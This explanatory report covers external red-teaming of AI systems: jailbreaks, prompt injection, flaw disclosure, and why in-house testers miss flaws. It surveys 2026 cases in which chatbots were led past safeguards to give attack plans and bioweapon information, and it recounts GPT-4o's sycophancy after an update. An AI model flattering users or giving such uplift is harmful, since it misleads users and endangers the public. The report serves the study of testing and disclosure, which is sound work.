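# External Red-Teaming of AI Systems: Flaws That In-House Researchers Miss and the Risks of Disclosing Them

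## What does it mean to open red-teaming to outsiders?

Red-teaming means testing a system for weaknesses by attacking it or trying to misuse it. Companies that build AI models red-team their own products before release and often afterward. External red-teaming is the same work done by people outside the company. The company hires or invites some of them, and others act on their own.

People disagree about how much freedom these outsiders should have. They keep finding flaws that a company's own staff missed, and a company cannot fix a flaw it does not know about. But publishing a flaw also reveals it to people who want to exploit it, and the worst fear is that a published flaw could help someone build a biological weapon. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, released the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.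 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced information that could help an attacker, but its table of results lists them only as Platforms A to D, so the public cannot tell which product produced which results.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term *red team* to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia's own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red was the Soviet Union. Computer security then adopted the idea. In the 1970s government and industry paid "tiger teams" to break into their own machines, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified systems. NIST, the US standards agency, lists a definition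 that keeps this sense, describing a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". In this tradition, someone who attacks a company's network without authorization would count as an intruder rather than a red team.

AI has blurred that line, because attacking a chatbot can take nothing more than typing. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of attendees signed up to test eight language models. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that such testing may involve no hacking, and that some experts think it is closer to the stress tests engineers run on ordinary software. Under the working definition from Majumdar and colleagues, AI red-teamers still typically work in a controlled setting with the developer's collaboration, which would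 exclude GAO's secret tests.

### Safeguards and the ways around them

In one harmless example from DEF CON, the player had to get a model to expose a fake credit card number. A developer that wants to stop its chatbot from doing this can use several kinds of safeguards, which are measures against misuse. It can train the model to refuse requests for card numbers, control who gets access, or look through past conversations for patterns of abuse. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, combines all three kinds on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it does so because no single safeguard is a perfect defense.

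The developer can also add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. On the card-number chatbot, a classifier could stop a reply containing sixteen digits even after the model has written it. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful content and sometimes block harmless content. Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block some requests that are probably innocent, and calls this range of requests the safety margin. As a result, a customer who asks how card numbers work in general may also get a refusal.

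A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that the chatbot in this example reveals something the developer meant to block. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor one unblocks only material in the safety margin, such as an explanation of how card numbers work, which was never dangerous. A narrow harmful one gets the card number and nothing else. The most serious is a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviors. The same technique would get the chatbot to reveal the card number and most of the other things the developer had tried to withhold.

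Someone has to decide what counts as "a wide range." *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's defenses against universal jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To succeed, testers had to get answers to all ten of a set of questions, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. A jailbreak can pass a test like this and still be useless on other subjects.

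The severity of a jailbreak depends on its breadth and also on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools they already have. Anthropic, in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell would have been severe when no other tool could find it, but today it would provide no uplift because every security scanner already detects the vulnerability.

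Most of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Anyone with a copy can remove the classifier or retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

### What counts as a flaw

Testers find more than jailbreaks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of a policy, even an unwritten one, on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw can exist without a victim, and also without an attacker, as when a chatbot gives bad mental health advice to a sincere user. An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if a certain wording makes it reveal card numbers,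 and an incident occurs if a thief then buys things with a real customer's number.

Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. "Flaw" covers both, so it is convenient in work that involves both professions.

Companies that open red-teaming to outsiders usually accept reports on only some kinds of flaws. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. OpenAI opened one for safety problems in March 2026, but excluded jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat information a search engine would find. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts reports on three of them in its reward program.

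A flaw in a model's behavior also differs from an ordinary security hole in a company's software. An ordinary hole, such as a website error that lets a stranger read other customers' chats, comes from a mistake in the code around the model, and a programmer can correct it. A jailbreak can work even when all of that code runs as intended, because the trouble lies in what the model learned in training. Companies keep separate reporting channels for the two. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for instance, takes jailbreaks and refers people who have found website or database weaknesses to a different policy.

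Safety and security flaws can overlap. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that hijacks someone else's AI agent, which may then leak that person's private data. OpenAI classifies this as a safety issue, although data theft is also a familiar security problem, and its safety and security teams may pass reports to each other.

The distinction matters most for repair. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which treats AI red-teaming as a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, warns that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch. Anthropic likewise considers software vulnerabilities generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or the classifier, which makes the jailbreak less likely to work but may not stop it entirely. Showing that a flaw exists also involves probability. OpenAI accepts a report of a prompt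 injection only if the attack works at least half the time.

*AI Red Teaming* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that people exaggerate the difference between AI and traditional software, which is also unpredictable. No general method can prove in advance how an arbitrary program will behave, and changing one byte of input can give an attacker full control of the machine. The argument is fair for finding flaws but weaker for fixing them, since a programmer who has found the faulty line in traditional software can usually rewrite it.

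### Who may test, and who is told

Opening red-teaming to outsiders can mean letting them do the testing or letting them learn the results. People arguing about it often conflate the two. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a panel of advisers to the Pentagon treated them separately. The panel wrote that members of a red team could come from inside or outside the organization, but it listed "leaking" findings to outsiders, which loses the confidence of decision makers, as a typical cause of failure.

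On who may test, Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), describe a spectrum that runs from a company's own staff through contractors to researchers with no contract at all. Real programs show finer steps:

- Employees test their own company's models.
- Hired or invited experts include government institutes that get access to a model before its release.
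- Vetted applicants have to be let in. For its biology bounty OpenAI asks for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience, and those it accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement.
- Registered researchers need only an account. Anthropic requires one from HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, before it will consider a report of an ordinary security hole.
- Anyone at all can use the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page to submit a universal jailbreak that concerns biological threats.

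Anyone with an account can test an AI system by typing prompts, but the company's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a cautious researcher may take those words to cover red-teaming. Longpre and Appel therefore ask companies to offer safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

The results of outside red-teaming may go only to the developer, or also to other developers and government. Longpre and Appel stress a practical reason for sharing them more widely, which is that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. FLARE-AI lets a person send a single report to several developers and coordinating bodies at once. The public may also be told, either in outline, learning that a flaw exists and how serious it is, or in enough detail to repeat it. How widely a flaw is disclosed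 affects how dangerous it is. Anthropic's draft scale gives a technique a discoverability score of zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is already public.

Testing can be open while publication stays restricted. Anyone can fill in Anthropic's jailbreak form, but the submissions go to Anthropic. Conversely, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a later version of Anthropic's classifiers, is open to every reader, but the testers were a limited group: red-teamers working with HackerOne, the British and American government institutes for AI testing, and the research organization FAR.AI. The table lists these and other arrangements.

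| Who may test | Developer alone is told | Other developers or government are told | Public is told in outline | Public is told in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | | | Anthropic's summary of its own tests on Fable 5 | |
| Hired or invited experts | | US government tests of Fable 5's safeguards | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | |
| Vetted applicants | Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks | | | |
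| Anyone who registers | Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security holes | | | |
| Anyone at all | Anthropic's public jailbreak form | FLARE-AI, from Longpre and colleagues | GAO's covert tests | Jailbreaks that people post on social media |

The top left cell is empty because nobody outside a company can cite an in-house test that the company has kept to itself. A finding can also move to the right over time. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then telling the public after a fix or a deadline. Full disclosure means publishing the details immediately.

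The two choices are also partly linked. A company can require vetted applicants to stay silent because they have signed an agreement, and it can remove them from the program if they break it. A developer that lets anyone test can ask people to report privately, but it cannot make them do so. The trade news site SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that, shortly after the release of Fable 5, a person known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed in a post on X to have got around the model's restrictions. Anthropic's view at the end of that month was that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 known so far were minor. Whether or not the claim was true, everyone on X could read it as soon as Anthropic could.

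## Why would a company's own researchers miss flaws?

A company's own testers know its model better than outsiders do and can start work before anyone else has access, but *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal testing cannot be sufficient for general-purpose AI. It is a position paper that draws on the experience of its 34 authors in machine learning, security, law and policy, and it does not count the flaws that in-house teams have missed. Some authors have ties to HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell bug bounty services and would gain from more outside testing, but others have ties to Google and Microsoft.

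In a talk with the same title, Longpre (2025) calls the companies' internal teams "phenomenal" and describes in-house, hired and independent testing as complementary. Even the leading critics of relying on in-house testing therefore want to add to it rather than replace it. Researchers have proposed several reasons why in-house testing misses flaws, and some have better evidence than others.

### Too few testers for too many uses

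No company's red team could try everything that hundreds of millions of users will try. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week in spring 2025, "across every culture and context". For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. Of the 13 who gave their team's size, ten put it at ten people or fewer. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. The biggest AI companies can afford larger teams, but even those could not cover everything. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which argues for public red-teaming, describes the field's main objective as a view of the entire "harm surface" of a system.

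Some flaws are also too rare for a small test to reveal. A model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt, so it may refuse a request many times and then comply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper led by Anthropic researchers, notes that a typical test set contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. If a failure occurs once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of showing it, but a billion queries will produce it about a thousand times.

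Jones and colleagues have a partial remedy. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behavior, even if it has not done so yet, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to a much larger number. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will really send. It can make up for a small number of queries, but it cannot forecast the risk from kinds of questions the team did not think to include, such as those from farmers or pharmacists.

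### Missing expertise

Researchers can miss a flaw that appears on their screen if they lack the knowledge to recognize it. A software engineer may be unable to tell whether a chatbot's detailed advice about handling a virus is dangerous or nonsense, while a virologist may know at once. Researchers may also miss a slur in a language that nobody on the team speaks, or a legal answer that is wrong in only one country.

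Majumdar and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that most employees who red-team have limited knowledge of linguistics, history, law and ethics, and that most testing covers only English. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI brings in outsiders who know about regional politics, medicine or law. For example, scientists helped the company judge how well its o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments. Ahmad and colleagues expect the problem to grow because, as models become more capable, people need to know more to judge how risky an answer is.

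A company can hire a virologist, but it is much harder to hire someone from every profession and language group. Professional knowledge also doesn't always carry over to AI. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked on a therapy chatbot that psychologists had helped design. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were fine in themselves, but often confused or annoyed users when a chatbot administered them.

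### Shared assumptions

People who work together tend to look for flaws in the same places. One interviewee told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how a model was trained let that knowledge guide their search for bugs, which makes them less creative. Another recalled a manager who told testers to skip any technique already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers had fixed it. If the engineers had left those techniques to the testers, nobody would have checked them.

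Management can also narrow the search by deciding in advance what counts as a problem. At one social media company, four people tested a chatbot against lists of forbidden keywords and discussed little else. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), another interview study, notes that definitions of risk reflect the values and priorities of whoever decides what to test. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teams more broadly for concentrating on the model and neglecting the people, software and institutions around it. They want red-teamers involved from the start of a project, early enough to ask whether it needs AI at all.

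Insiders can also correct this. Majumdar and colleagues recount that before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence analysts agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. Israel responded by setting up a unit within military intelligence to argue the opposite of the prevailing view. An AI company could do something similar, although its designated dissenters would still depend on it for their salaries.

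### Deadlines and commercial incentives

Red-teaming often starts late. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said it started after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw requires expensive rework and may delay the release. One red-teamer said that on the fifth day of an exercise the boss hinted that the defenders should win, because this "would avoid a lot of potential trouble later on."

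A short test can also miss flaws that take time to develop. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples such as problems involving long tasks, a model's memory or large groups of AI agents. It proposes a minimum testing period before a company may use a new model internally, starting at ten days and possibly rising to ninety. The reasoning is plausible, but the post gives no data on how many flaws the extra days would catch.

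Companies would face commercial pressure even without deadlines. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company did not want to be the worst in the industry on AI safety, but aimed to be "the second least" compliant, because being the safest would make the product worse for customers. These interviews show that such pressures exist, but they can't establish how common the pressures are, because Ren and colleagues found many participants through personal networks and several worked at universities.

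*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 sources published later, mostly by outsiders, covered subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped to sell the product or met a legal requirement. However, companies may test for things they never report, and the study left out biosecurity, where the fear of a catastrophe gives them more reason to look hard for flaws.

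### Products that change after testing

Even a thorough test applies only to the version tested. Ahmad and colleagues warn that companies update models often, so a few months later a finding may no longer hold or may understate the risk. They also point out that only the released product fully represents the safeguards users will encounter, including monitoring and rule enforcement. A team that tests before launch is therefore testing a slightly different system from the one people will use.

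OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Between May 2024 and the following spring, the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each combining many small changes that staff had tested separately. Every change in the April update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

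A product can also change without an update, as users find new purposes for it and other companies connect it to new tools. OpenAI acknowledged that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year before, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

### A simple model of discovery

A little probability shows how much these reasons matter. Suppose a system has a flaw, and tester *i* has a probability $p_i$ of finding it. If the testers' chances are independent, the probability that all *n* of them miss it is

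$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

In an example with invented numbers, twenty insiders each have a 1% chance of finding a flaw, perhaps because it concerns a field they know little about. The chance that they all miss it is 0.99^20, or 82%. Five outside specialists with a 20% chance each would have a 33% chance of all missing it. If both groups look, the chance that everyone misses it is 27%. The company would need about 111 insiders of the same kind to match the five specialists.

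Jones and colleagues use the same product for queries instead of testers, which is why small risks add up over billions of uses.

The formula overstates how many flaws large teams of similar people find, because it assumes that people miss flaws independently of one another. If half of all flaws lie in a blind spot that every insider shares, and each insider has a 2% chance of finding each flaw in the other half, the average chance is still 1%. The table compares this case with the original one, assuming that the specialists do not share the blind spot.

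| Who tests | Chance the flaw survives, if testers are independent | Chance it survives, if insiders share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 insiders | 82% | 83% |
| 200 insiders | 13% | 51% |
| 5 outside specialists | 33% | 33% |
| 20 insiders and 5 specialists | 27% | 27% |
| 200 insiders and 5 specialists | 4% | 17% |

The blind spot hardly matters with twenty insiders but matters a great deal with two hundred, because the extra people keep searching the half that their colleagues have already searched. A flaw has at least a 50% chance of being missed, however many insiders the company hires. More generally, if each insider's average chance of finding a flaw stays the same, a shared blind spot always makes it more likely that a team of two or more will miss the flaw.

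The example doesn't prove that outsiders are better. Nobody has measured the 1% and the 20%, and outsiders can also share blind spots. According to *Security practices in AI development* (2025), citing Feffer and colleagues, outside testing often relies on crowd workers who find the easiest flaws and on experts mostly from universities and AI companies. Companies may also share a contractor. In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real systems during tests by one vendor, Irregular, which later confirmed that all the breaches belonged to the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the four seemingly separate failures were largely one problem at one supplier.

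A clean result therefore means little without some idea of who tested the system and how. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, especially if the red team had limited access or resources.

### What only insiders can find

Insiders have more access to the model than outsiders do. They have its weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and can study what happens inside the model as it answers. They can also test versions without safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who got past every defense. This is hard for outsiders to learn if the model only refuses their requests. Jones and colleagues, for instance, generated their test queries with a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. But such versions have drawbacks. Ahmad and colleagues note that a model at an early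 stage of training can be harder to use and may not show everything it can do.

Usage logs can reveal sycophancy that a single conversation would not, because one flattering answer looks like politeness until it forms part of a pattern. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback after the April update and concluded within about two days that something was wrong. Users could see the flattery, but looking for the cause required knowledge of the model's design. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

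Other problems leave no trace in a model's answers. Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report with authority on where training data came from or on the labor behind content moderation. In the discovery model, an outsider has almost no chance of finding such a flaw, and adding more outsiders does not help.

Companies can share some of these advantages with outside testers. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported that the company had not named any partners or set terms of access.

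### Missed, known or accepted

When an outsider reports a flaw, the company's testers may have found it months earlier. A flaw is *missed* if nobody at the company was aware of it, *known* if someone found it and the company left it in place, and *accepted* if the company decided it wasn't worth fixing. All the reasons above can cause a company to miss a flaw, but deadlines and commercial incentives can also lead it to leave a flaw it knows about in place.

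Ren and colleagues heard about a red team that tested weather prediction software and managed to pause the sensors feeding the AI system. The defenders could not fix the weakness, which lay in the architecture, and angry managers ordered the attacks to stop. More testers would not have helped, since the red team had already found the flaw.

Companies often accept some flaws when a safeguard has to separate harmful requests from innocent ones. In another invented example, a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. On a strict setting, its safety classifier stops 99 of the harmful requests but also blocks 10,000 innocent ones. On a looser setting, it stops 90 and blocks 1,000. A company that chooses the looser setting lets nine more harmful requests through to avoid blocking 9,000 innocent ones. That may be reasonable if the harmful requests are for rude poems, but reckless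 if they are for help with a biological weapon. An outsider who then gets a harmful answer has found a real failure. But the company already expected failures of this kind, even if it had never seen that particular prompt, so it is more useful to debate how strict the setting should be.

The three are hard to tell apart from outside, and a single flaw can have elements of each. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, but its pre-release checks didn't test for it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. The company weighed this against good test results and positive reactions from a small group of users, and decided to launch. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let such warnings block a launch even when the metrics look good.

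## What have outsiders found?

Four cases made public in 2026 illustrate what outsiders find and how hard the findings can be to interpret. The GAO, several biologists and the technology company Cisco each got chatbots to produce material that might help someone plan an attack. A small security firm, Hacktron, got into OpenAI's internal code.

In each case, it matters whether the company had missed the flaw, known about it or accepted it. In the three chatbot cases, it also matters whether anyone compared the answers with what a search engine or an open-weight model would give, because without that comparison nobody can tell how much uplift the chatbot provided.

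### The government's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to investigate how people could misuse commercial AI. With help from experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario.

The investigators had no more access than any customer. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), describes how they posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI, started with free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. They began with prepared prompts from academic studies, NIST and the research nonprofit MITRE. These prompts failed on all four platforms, but when the investigators improvised, every platform eventually produced information for an attack.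 A company that tested its chatbot only against known prompts could have concluded that the chatbot was safe.

GAO planned to end each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four tests ended in under 12 hours, though GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or removing information, but the investigators got past them with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". According to Brinsa, one company suspended the undercover account after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

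GAO called a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out using what the platform had supplied. An attack based on a viable plan might still fail, because success also depends on factors such as the weather and the police. To check the plans, GAO consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. Investigators also looked for the suggested materials, checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited some of the suggested places. They built nothing, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. The plans contained mistakes, including one plan that relied on a crowd on a day when the chosen place had no event.

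This is more checking than most tests of chatbots get, but the investigators ran the test only once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four attempts succeeded, so such failures are probably not rare. But four attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, because even if each had only a 50% chance of success, all four would succeed one time in sixteen. The results also could not show which product is safest, even if GAO had named the platforms in them, because no platform faced both scenarios.

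The tests also had no comparison group. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says the platforms assembled it within hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise take. That is plausible, but the time saved is an estimate because nobody attempted the same task with a search engine.

Nobody attempted it with an open-weight model either. The House Homeland Security Committee came closer in a closed-door demonstration in 2026. According to AI Law Wiki, lawmakers tried mainstream chatbots alongside models with their refusal mechanisms deactivated, and researchers showed that the altered models would give instructions for violence. Someone whose request ChatGPT refuses might therefore use an altered model instead. The demonstration did not measure whether the altered models' plans would be as good as those GAO obtained.

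GAO published the outline of each plan and redacted the details. It also gave its findings to the companies that asked for them. All four companies said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, so the results may not describe the products people use now.

OpenAI gave the most specific reply. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy. This failure rate of under 1% is compatible with GAO's verdict. If failures are independent, a user who receives 100 answers has about a 60% chance of getting at least one that falls short. OpenAI also graded single responses, whereas GAO judged what the investigators had at the end of the conversation, and answers that are acceptable individually can add up to a plan.

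The companies had probably never seen these particular conversations, but they knew about the general weakness. In October 2024 GAO had already reported that developers recognized their models might still be vulnerable to attack. Anthropic acknowledged in its letter to GAO that "a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content out of an AI system".

Some of the answers may also reflect the companies' choices. OpenAI considers 322 of its 325 responses acceptable. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it has separate moderation policies for registered, paying customers in the United States. The investigators were paying customers, so if those policies are looser, the company had accepted some of the risk that GAO found.

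The findings quickly had a political effect. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, and one of the first hearings will concern AI risks, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

### The biologists' transcripts

GAO's scenarios did not involve biology, where the fear of a catastrophe is greatest. In April 2026, the New York Times published *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, which drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper.

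An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot produced a plan for a biological attack that covered points Relman had not thought to ask about. He was so shaken that he went for a walk to clear his head.

He has not named the chatbot, because he signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker, and he asked the newspaper to withhold the details of the plan. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

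The company may well have missed this flaw until Relman found it, which would fit the argument that in-house teams lack expertise. After responding, the company knew about any part of the flaw that remained. The public doesn't know which product Relman tested or what changed, so it cannot judge whether he or the company was right about the fix.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic and has continued to probe the leading chatbots. He gave the newspaper conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that touched on making or spreading harmful biological material, but withheld others he judged too dangerous to share. A third scientist, who asked for anonymity, obtained 8,000 words of instructions for making a dangerous virus from Google's Deep Research tool. The instructions contained errors, but the scientist thought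 they could still have helped someone with bad intentions.

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic." Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Experts can tell from a transcript whether an answer is accurate and relevant. But reading a transcript is a weak test of uplift, because the reader has to guess what the user would have found without the chatbot. Experts also can't determine from a transcript whether such answers make a weapon feasible.

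The companies disputed the uplift, saying that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. OpenAI said that one of Esvelt's examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm." Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. The companies have an interest in this conclusion, and the Times is itself suing OpenAI over copyright. A trial in which some people used a chatbot and others only a search engine would be better evidence than either side's opinion.

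Google's biology experts reviewed Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model and decided that the information was public and harmless, so Google does not regard those answers as a flaw. It responded differently to the virus instructions, saying that its newest models would no longer answer that request or others it considered "more serious".

Anthropic accepted a risk more openly. Esvelt said the company had adjusted Claude's filters to make it refuse to discuss one threat to agriculture. When the Times asked about it, the current version of Claude refused but offered to continue the conversation with an older version, which went into detail. Sanderford said the company did this deliberately, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

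The newspaper also tried a standard jailbreak on ChatGPT, and it worked. OpenAI said it regularly monitors for such weaknesses. Since journalists already knew the technique, the company probably knew it too and had not managed to fix the flaw.

Esvelt hopes public scrutiny will push companies to make their products safer, but he worries that news articles could guide an attacker. "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix," he told the Times. He wants companies to block a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. That would mean refusing more legitimate scientists unless the approval process worked well.

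### Cisco's success rate

Transcripts show what a chatbot can produce but not how often it does so. In July 2026 researchers at Cisco, which sells networking equipment and security products, measured how often they could get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to obtain information about biological weapons. They obtained it within five turns, where a turn is one message and its answer. The success rate reached 88%, and no model resisted fully, according to Constantin (2026), *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relays the results from The Wall Street Journal.

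How alarming Cisco's 88% success rate is depends on what Cisco counted as a success. In an invented example, researchers make 100 attempts. In 88, the chatbot answers instead of refusing, in 30 the answer is accurate and specific, and in five it contains something hard to find through a library or search engine. The researchers could correctly report a success rate of 88%, 30% or 5%. Anthropic's ten-question test for a universal jailbreak uses a demanding definition of success.

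The number of turns matters too. If a tester has the same independent chance *p* of success on each turn, the chance of at least one success in five turns is

$$1-(1-p)^5.$$

This reaches 88% when *p* is only about 35%. Real turns are not independent, since each message builds on the conversation, but the example shows why a five-turn rate is not comparable to a single-prompt rate. The 88% is also the highest rate, so it does not describe a typical result.

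A success rate of this kind measures how often safeguards fail, regardless of whether the answers contain textbook material or something more dangerous. To estimate uplift, Cisco would have had to compare the answers with a baseline of what people can find with other tools.

The companies knew the subject was dangerous. OpenAI had rated both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 "High" for biological risk. Constantin also reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". A company can see such conversations in its own logs without Cisco's help.

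Some of the failures may occur because companies keep safeguards loose enough to let legitimate users through. Claude's safeguards blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a disease outbreak, and stricter safeguards would block more legitimate users. Cisco's rate doesn't separate attacks that succeeded because the companies failed to foresee them from attacks that succeeded because the companies chose less strict safeguards.

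### The breach of OpenAI's systems

Hacktron found an ordinary security hole, and the evidence for it is much clearer. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how the three Hacktron researchers combined two flaws on July 25, 2026. One was in the software behind OpenAI's community forum, which another company, Discourse, hosts. The other was in OpenAI's sign-in system. Together the flaws let the researchers take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through these, reach OpenAI's internal code.

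The researchers had no inside access, but they used Anthropic's Claude to examine the forum's software. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) puts their spending on AI at under $3,000. Nobody had to get ChatGPT to say anything it shouldn't, but reports that emphasized Claude's role, such as *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026), could give the false impression that the flaw was in an AI model.

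The researchers gained access to OpenAI's code less than 72 hours after their first discovery. They submitted a harmless change to the code to prove their access, then stopped testing. They had already reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty, and OpenAI confirmed about 14 hours after that report that it had fixed its side. Discourse had a fix ready within two days and published a security notice on July 28. Hacktron published its account on September 13, seven weeks after the breach.

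The researchers' change appeared in OpenAI's code, and OpenAI confirmed and repaired the flaw, so no panel of experts had to decide whether this attack was viable. Comparing the attack with a search engine would be pointless, since no search engine gives access to a company's private files. Testers in the other cases have to rely on judgment because nobody can test a plan for a biological weapon this way without doing something terrible.

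OpenAI almost certainly missed the flaw in its sign-in system, because it had every reason to fix it and did so within a day of learning about it. The forum's flaw is harder to classify as missed, known or accepted. It was in a widely used image-processing component, whose developers had changed the faulty code the year before without documenting the change as a security fix. The version that Discourse used never received the change. The researchers later found the same component in software at Slack, Meta and GitHub.

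When OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on September 1, it explained that its bounty explicitly excluded testing of the forum and that the award was only for the flaw on OpenAI's own side. Companies commonly exclude systems that other firms run, but this one led to OpenAI's own code, and a researcher who strictly followed the rules would not have found the route.

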